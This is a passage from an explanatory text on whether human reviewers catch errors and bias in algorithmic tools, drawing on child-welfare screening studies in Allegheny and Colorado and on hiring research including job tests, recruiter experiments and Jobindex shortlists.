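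Some database searches were wrongly returning zeros, so the model missed parts of a family's history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low and others too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

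Workers used the score. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, but it chose different ones. Among reports that a correct score would have labelled "mandatory", the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

But workers did not follow the displayed score blindly, particularly when it was too low. When the displayed score was from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of reports whose correct score was higher than that and about 30 per cent of the others. These extra investigations were usually worthwhile. The county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, but to only 15 per cent of the other families it investigated in this range.

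Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. When a score overstated the risk, they were less likely to investigate only if it was in the highest range. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that the screen labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of that 57 per cent may have needed a visit anyway, since the correct score could be fairly high without reaching the cut-off. But one would expect workers to respond differently to scores that were too high and too low if they feared missing a child in danger more than visiting a family unnecessarily. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland that found an opposite tendency. When clerical errors produced the wrong sentencing recommendation in violent cases, judges tended to accept recommendations that were too lenient and discount those that were too harsh. An office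 therefore cannot assume that a reviewer who catches one kind of error will catch the other as readily.

Call workers could disregard a score without knowing that the system was faulty. A worker who heard a worrying call and read in the county's records that the family had a long history could decide to investigate regardless of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered a great deal that workers had access to the original records and time to read them. They also point out that the workers had made these decisions for years without a score and knew how to interpret the records, which may not be true of people hired later.

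The tool did not show which facts had produced a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing them might have helped staff discover the fault, because a worker could have seen a zero where the records listed three earlier reports. But a summary on the screen might also have discouraged workers from opening the records. They would then have seen only the faulty data, without the independent information that let them correct for it.

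### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny study has no comparison group that decided on the same calls without a score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They saw a score from 1 to 20 for only a randomly chosen group of the families. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022.

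The score predicted whether the county would remove a child from home within two years, based mostly on the family's earlier contact with child welfare. The new allegation did not affect it. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could therefore score low, although state law required an investigation. Another child could score high because of old reports even if the new one didn't describe abuse. Before the trial, the county used examples like these to train staff not to decide by the score alone. Using the tool was voluntary, and teams recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

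Children did better when the team had the score. In the group without it, there were about 166 hospital admissions involving injuries for every 1,000 children during the follow-up period. The tool reduced this by about 34, or 21 per cent, but the estimate is uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 71 to a rise of about three. Grimon and Mills rely more on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations and was only just statistically significant. They found no significant change in how often the county received new reports about the children or removed them from home.

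Better choices about whom to visit seem to explain the improvement. The county investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the score. When teams had the score, investigators found an injury on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also suffered somewhat less harm afterwards when the score was available, which suggests that the teams missed fewer children who needed a visit.

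Yet teams with the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have used it as a prompt to think about the family's history and circumstances. Their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention custody or other children in the family, and more likely to mention what was new and what had happened before. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those whose notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on whether the new report suggested a change. They can't rule out that any reminder to think about family history would have had a similar effect.

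The tool may also have corrected the workers. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the tool, the rates were similar. The trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

The law did not allow the researchers to let the score decide cases by itself, so they simulated that option, much as the New York bail researchers did. They estimated that social workers with the score would do better than the score alone. Random assignment supports the finding that the score helped the workers, but not this estimate. The estimate is still plausible, because the workers knew the allegation, which was not an input to the model.

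### Why some caseworkers disagreed and others did not

| Setting | What staff knew apart from the system's answer | What made disagreement difficult | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | The person's answers in an interview | Little time, and fear of having to justify a change | Clerks changed about 0.6% of profiles |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The application, but not why the system had flagged it | A harsh rule on small mistakes | Review failed to protect many families |
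| Allegheny hotline | The caller's account and the original records | Supervisor's approval, for the highest scores only | Workers corrected many scores that were too low, and fewer that were too high |
| Colorado child protection | The caller's account, the records and colleagues' views | No duty to use or follow the score | Teams made better choices with the score than without it |

The workers in Allegheny and Colorado caught errors even though they, like the Dutch officials, saw only a number with no explanation. They could manage without one because they had their own evidence about whether a child was in danger, which was the question they had to answer. An explanation might have helped the Dutch officials, who had to decide whether something was wrong with a file after the flag had already suggested that something was.

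Having other information is not enough either. The Polish clerk met the unemployed person in person and could have learned far more than any of the 22 answers conveyed, but had no time to use that information and would have had to defend the result. Formal authority doesn't explain much either, since Polish clerks could change a profile, while hotline workers needed permission to depart from the highest scores.

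Although the hotline workers needed permission to depart from the screen's label, they and their supervisors decided against investigating 34 per cent of the reports it labelled mandatory. The effort of asking for approval may have mattered less because a worker who had just assessed the call already had reasons to give. The Polish clerk would have had to find reasons from scratch to challenge a number calculated from answers the clerk had typed in. This suggests that officials can object to a system's result with less effort when their job has already required them to form a view of the case.

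Four cases cannot prove this, because they differ in other ways. A mistake that ends in a child's death is far more visible than an unsuitable job-training offer, so hotline workers have a stronger reason to be careful. Researchers also measured different things. In Allegheny they knew the correct score and could count departures from it, but in Poland there was no agreed correct profile for each unemployed person.

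Ruth's officer would be in the same position as the Polish clerk if the screen showed "recover £120" and the officer had to give a reason only for changing it. The office could at least ask for a sentence of explanation whether the officer accepts the demand or cancels it. If each sentence takes a minute to write, 50,000 cases a year would take about 830 hours, or half of one officer's time. Officers might come to rely on a stock phrase, so a manager would have to check some of the sentences against the files, where it would be easy to spot an explanation that left out the hospital letter.

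## Do recruiters correct hiring tools?

Recruiters, like caseworkers, usually have the final say on a system's recommendations. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. But reading 2,000 CVs at one minute each takes more than 33 hours, which makes it tempting to approve whatever the tool suggests.

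Hiring decisions are also easier to test than decisions about whether someone had a "good reason". An employer can see later whether the people it hired stayed and did the job well, though it can't see how the people it turned away would have done.

### Overruling a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms gradually introduced an online test of skills and personality that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whoever they preferred. The data include about 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after the test was introduced.

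The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because they paid for weeks of training, and half the workers who left did so within 99 days. After a firm introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues then compared managers who usually followed the ratings with managers who often overruled them. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who was not hired. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. Four greens were passed over for the yellow applicant, which makes four exceptions. The maximum is 16, which would result from hiring both reds ahead of the eight better-rated applicants, so the manager's exception rate is 25 per cent.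 The average rate in the study was 22 per cent.

Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. When a manager's rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average, their hires stayed for 6 to 7 per cent less time. The comparison was between managers at the same location with similar numbers of green, yellow and red applicants.

Managers who more often overruled the test hired worse people. If managers had overruled it only when they knew something useful, such as how well a candidate had interviewed, those who did so more often should have hired better people. Hoffman and colleagues also checked several ways the managers might still have been right.

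Some managers may have faced unusually weak green applicants. To test this, the researchers looked at green applicants whom a manager passed over for a yellow one but hired in a later month. These greens stayed in the job about 4 per cent longer than the yellows, although that estimate is imprecise. The difference was clearer when managers had chosen a red applicant first. The greens they had passed over stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12 per cent longer.

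Managers who made more exceptions also did not hire noticeably more productive people, so they do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster work. This comparison covers about 62,000 workers for whom the researchers had a measure of output per hour, such as the number of calls handled.

The third possibility, that green applicants turned the job down, is harder to rule out because the data do not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would appear to have overruled the test. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis using only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

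These checks make it unlikely that managers' superior knowledge explains most of the exceptions, though some exceptions may still have been correct. The comparison with passed-over applicants includes only people whom a manager eventually hired, which is the selective labels problem from the bail studies. The firms also did not choose at random which managers could overrule the test.

The study supports giving managers less discretion in hiring for this kind of job, but the case is weaker for more complicated jobs. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues could not tell whether the managers favoured certain groups or were too confident in their own interviews. The results therefore concern accuracy and provide little evidence about discrimination.

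### Better tools and less effort

A recruiter may also make mistakes by following a tool without checking it. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that this becomes more likely as the tool improves, because a recruiter gains less from reading applications carefully when the tool is usually right.

In an invented example, a recruiter who reads CVs catches 60 per cent of a hiring tool's errors and never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Each error she catches is worth £10 to her, perhaps through a bonus, and she values the effort of reading a CV at £1.20. If the tool is right 75 per cent of the time, she gains an average of £1.50 per CV by reading, so she reads them, and 90 per cent of the final decisions are right. If the tool is right 85 per cent of the time, she would gain only 90p per CV, so she stops reading them, and the share of final decisions that are right falls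 to 85 per cent.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each. Their task was to judge applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). The test data gave Dell'Acqua a known right answer, which real hiring seldom provides. He gave a random selection of the recruiters recommendations from a tool, and varied the tool's quality.

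Recruiters with the lower-quality tool were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. Collins also quotes a stronger claim from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, that recruiters with the better tool made worse decisions than those with a poorer tool or none.

Even if Mollick is right, an employer should not choose a bad tool to keep its recruiters attentive. In the invented example, a tool that was right 95 per cent of the time would beat the careful recruiter and the weaker tool together, even if nobody checked it. The danger is greatest when a tool still makes many mistakes but is good enough that people stop checking it. The experiment used professionals, but on a set task without the consequences of a real vacancy, so it is better evidence about how much effort recruiters make than about how often employers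 hire the wrong person.

### Recommendations that favour one group

Many employers want recruiters to catch a hiring tool's discrimination as well as its poor choices. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would correct a tool that preferred candidates of one race. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 online participants across 16 occupations, half of them highly paid and half poorly paid.

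For each decision, participants read five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men. To match their qualifications, the researchers had asked 40 other people to rate work histories, then used those with the most similar ratings. They signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic organisations. The fifth candidate lacked the right qualifications and was included mainly to disguise the purpose of the study.

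The participants sometimes saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had set them in advance. To simulate a moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models preferred white candidates in a CV-sorting test, then copied or reversed that preference. For a severe bias, the tool recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Since participants had to choose three people, almost all had to pick a majority from one group.

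| Recommendations for highly paid jobs | How often the tool favoured white men | How often participants chose mostly white men |
|---|---|---|
| None | No recommendation | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white men | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other men | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other men | 0% | 9% |

Without a biased tool, participants chose the two groups about equally often. When the tool was moderately biased, their choices reproduced its bias almost exactly, and when it was severely biased, they resisted only a little. Participants who called the recommendations poor still changed their choices in some conditions. Hiring experience did not appear to protect people either, but the study was not designed to test this.

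Following the tool was less foolish than the design makes it look. When two CVs are equally good, a participant loses nothing by using the recommendation to break the tie, and has no error to find in the file. But if thousands of recruiters break ties the same way, equally qualified people have unequal chances of an interview. The experiment is strong evidence that a person can pass on a tool's discrimination without making a visibly bad choice. It did not test whether participants would have followed the tool if it had recommended a worse candidate.

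The participants were not recruiters at work, and each made only four decisions. A recruiter who used the same tool every day might notice that it rarely recommended Black applicants, or might get used to its choices. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13 per cent, but the direct comparisons were not statistically significant.

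In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from a discriminatory system and others from one programmed to be fair.

The professionals were equally likely to follow fair and unfair advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission unit that published an account of the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) emphasized that the professionals largely ignored the advice. Both accounts can be true, because people who ignore most advice can still follow fair and unfair advice equally often.

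Suppose, for illustration, that equal numbers of equally qualified men and women apply for 100 interview places. Without a tool, recruiters would choose 55 men. A discriminatory tool would choose 60 and a fair one 50. If recruiters follow the tool for 30 per cent of places and their own judgement for the rest, they choose 56.5 men on average with the discriminatory tool and 53.5 with the fair one. The fair tool reduces the imbalance, but the recruiters' own preference for men still affects the shortlist. If they followed the tool for 80 per cent of places, they would choose 59 men with the discriminatory tool and 51 with the fair one.

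Heavy reliance on a hiring tool can reduce or increase discrimination, depending on whether the tool is fairer than the recruiters. A rule that only requires a person to take part, without any measurement of how fair the tool and the recruiters are, could have either effect. The EU's AI Act will require employers to assign competent overseers to high-risk recruitment systems, but the European Commission's experiment suggests that professional experience does not enable people to recognise unfair advice.

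### Real shortlists in Denmark

Recruiters have done better where they could look for candidates themselves. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a tool suggested 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could examine the suggestions before searching the database, or skip them. They could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

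Kaya and Bogers divided the share of women's CVs that the recruiters selected by the corresponding share for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal selection rates. For each job, they compared the candidates the recruiters had contacted with the same number of the tool's highest-ranked suggestions.

| How candidates reached the list | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Tool's highest-ranked suggestions, for all jobs | 0.70 |
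| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who examined the suggestions | 0.85 |
| – people they contacted from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| – people they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the tool together produced fairer lists than either alone. The evidence that recruiters improved on the tool is stronger than the evidence that the tool improved the recruiters. In the jobs where recruiters examined the suggestions, the tool's choices had a ratio of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for the people the recruiters finally contacted. Both figures come from the same jobs, so a difference in the type of work cannot explain the gap.

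Comparing recruiters who examined the suggestions with those who skipped them is less reliable, because recruiters chose which jobs to use the tool for, often based on difficulty and industry. Suppose the database has equal numbers of men and women, and recruiters contact 16 men and four women for each building job, and six men and 14 women for each nursing job. If they fill equal numbers of both jobs, the ratio of women to men contacted is 0.82. If they fill three building jobs for every two nursing jobs, it falls to 0.67, even though they treat the candidates for each job the same as before. The paper also gives the gap between the two groups as 0.063, but the averages it reports differ by only 0.041, which casts doubt on its claim that the gap is statistically significant.

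Women were still at a disadvantage after recruiters had intervened. Kaya and Bogers also compared men and women whose CVs the system had put in the same job category, and found that recruiters contacted men at a higher rate in about 85 per cent of the 87 categories. In construction, recruiters contacted women at 58 per cent of the rate for men.

The group of candidates usually became more balanced as recruiters moved from brief summaries to opening CVs and then to contacting people. Kaya and Bogers think this is because recruiters examined candidates more carefully at the later stages. They suggest that heavy workloads may explain why the ratios varied from month to month, because Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods. If they are right, an employer that uses a tool to double each recruiter's caseload could lose the benefit of having the recruiter.

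A simpler reason the result differs from Wilson's may be that Jobindex recruiters could look for people outside the tool's list and did not see anyone's gender, whereas Wilson's participants had to choose from five people and could see signs of their race. Like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, the recruiters had evidence of their own. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, though, because Kaya and Bogers studied gender rather than race and recorded whom recruiters contacted, not whom employers hired.

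### Using a tool without taking its advice

A tool can also support a decision without proposing one. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, admissions officers saw a score from one of two similar models as a rough signal. They saw no warning that the score was uncertain or that the other model might have scored the applicant differently. The experiment could therefore test whether the arbitrary choice of model affected applicants, but not whether such a warning would make officers more careful.

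The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. Showing officers the higher score raised these applicants' admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with an increase of up to about one percentage point. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one point would improve their chances by a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect but doesn't rule out one that would matter to an applicant.

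The study also does not establish why the effect was small. Officers may have ignored the scores, or used them but treated a six and a seven as nearly the same. Lee and colleagues found no clear difference between demographic groups in how officers responded. But both models learned from past admissions, and officers who ignore small differences between the models' scores could still share any bias common to both.

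Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested another division of the work at a recruitment firm. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and used them, along with standardised test results, to decide whom to hire.

Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more job offers than those interviewed by people, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. If recruiters made offers to 100 of every 1,000 applicants after human interviews, they would make offers to 112 after AI interviews. The researchers assigned applicants at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from better applicants choosing the AI.

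In the four steps of a decision, the AI helped to establish the facts while the recruiter kept the judgement. The trial shows that an organisation can delegate an interview without delegating the final choice, and that doing so can change the result. It is less clear that the judgement stays wholly with a person. If the interviewer never asks about a gap in someone's employment, the recruiter may not hear the explanation that would have justified an offer, however carefully they evaluate the answers. An offer also shows only that the applicant impressed the recruiter, not that they will be good at the job.

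The benefit came from collecting information, not from recruiters correcting a recommendation. The recruiters evaluated interview answers and a test result, whereas Wilson's participants saw the tool's recommendations alongside the CVs. An employer that wants recruiters to exercise judgement therefore has a reason to use AI to interview applicants but not to recommend them, although no trial here compared the two arrangements with the same applicants.

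### Accuracy and discrimination can move apart

| Evidence | Setting | Main result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job test at 15 firms | Real hiring, not randomised | Managers who overruled more often hired people who left sooner | Accuracy |
| 181 recruiters judging maths ability | Set task with professionals, randomised | A better tool led recruiters to check less | Effort and accuracy |
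| 528 people choosing from five CVs | Online task, randomised | People reproduced the tool's racial preferences | Discrimination |
| 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany | Experiment with hiring and lending decisions | People followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often | Discrimination |
| Searches at Jobindex | Real recruiting, not randomised | Recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the tool suggested | Discrimination, with some evidence on accuracy |
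| University admissions | Real decisions, randomised scores | The choice between two models made little difference | Influence of the score |
| AI voice interviews | Real hiring, randomised | Recruiters made 12% more offers | Recruiters' judgement of applicants |

A recruiter may improve the quality of a shortlist while making it less fair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, with equal numbers of suitable people in each group. The tool shortlists 20 men and 20 women, and 14 of each are suitable. A recruiter used to work at a firm that employed many of the men, and knows which of them were good. She replaces four women, one of whom is suitable, with four men, three of whom are suitable. The shortlist now has 30 suitable people instead of 28, but it has 24 men and 16 women.

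The recruiter's changes made the shortlist more accurate, raising the number of suitable people from 28 to 30. But she has chosen 24 men and 16 women, and women's selection rate has fallen to two-thirds of men's. She had useful information only about men. An employer that checked whether her overrides were right would praise her, while one that checked only the tool for bias, as New York City's Local Law 144 requires, would find equal selection rates and miss the gap she had created.

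Conversely, a recruiter might replace men with women at random to balance an unequal shortlist, and lose suitable people. There was little sign of this trade-off at Jobindex, where jobs with more balanced lists received a slightly higher share of positive replies from candidates, though the relationship was almost negligible. However, a candidate's interest in a vacancy is only a weak sign of whether they could do the job, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired.

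An employer with records like those Hoffman and colleagues used could check how long people hired against the test's advice stayed, and whether managers made these exceptions more often for white applicants or for men. If managers hired 40 yellow-rated men ahead of green-rated applicants but only 10 yellow-rated women, and the groups of men and women were similar in size and ratings, the employer would have reason to investigate even if those men did well.

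Employers need some information about sex or ethnicity to do this, but they often hide it from recruiters to prevent discrimination. Jobindex stopped asking new candidates for their gender in September 2021 for that reason. Kaya and Bogers then had to guess many candidates' gender from their first names to measure whether women were getting fewer contacts. An employer could avoid such guessing by asking candidates and keeping their answers in a separate file that recruiters cannot open.
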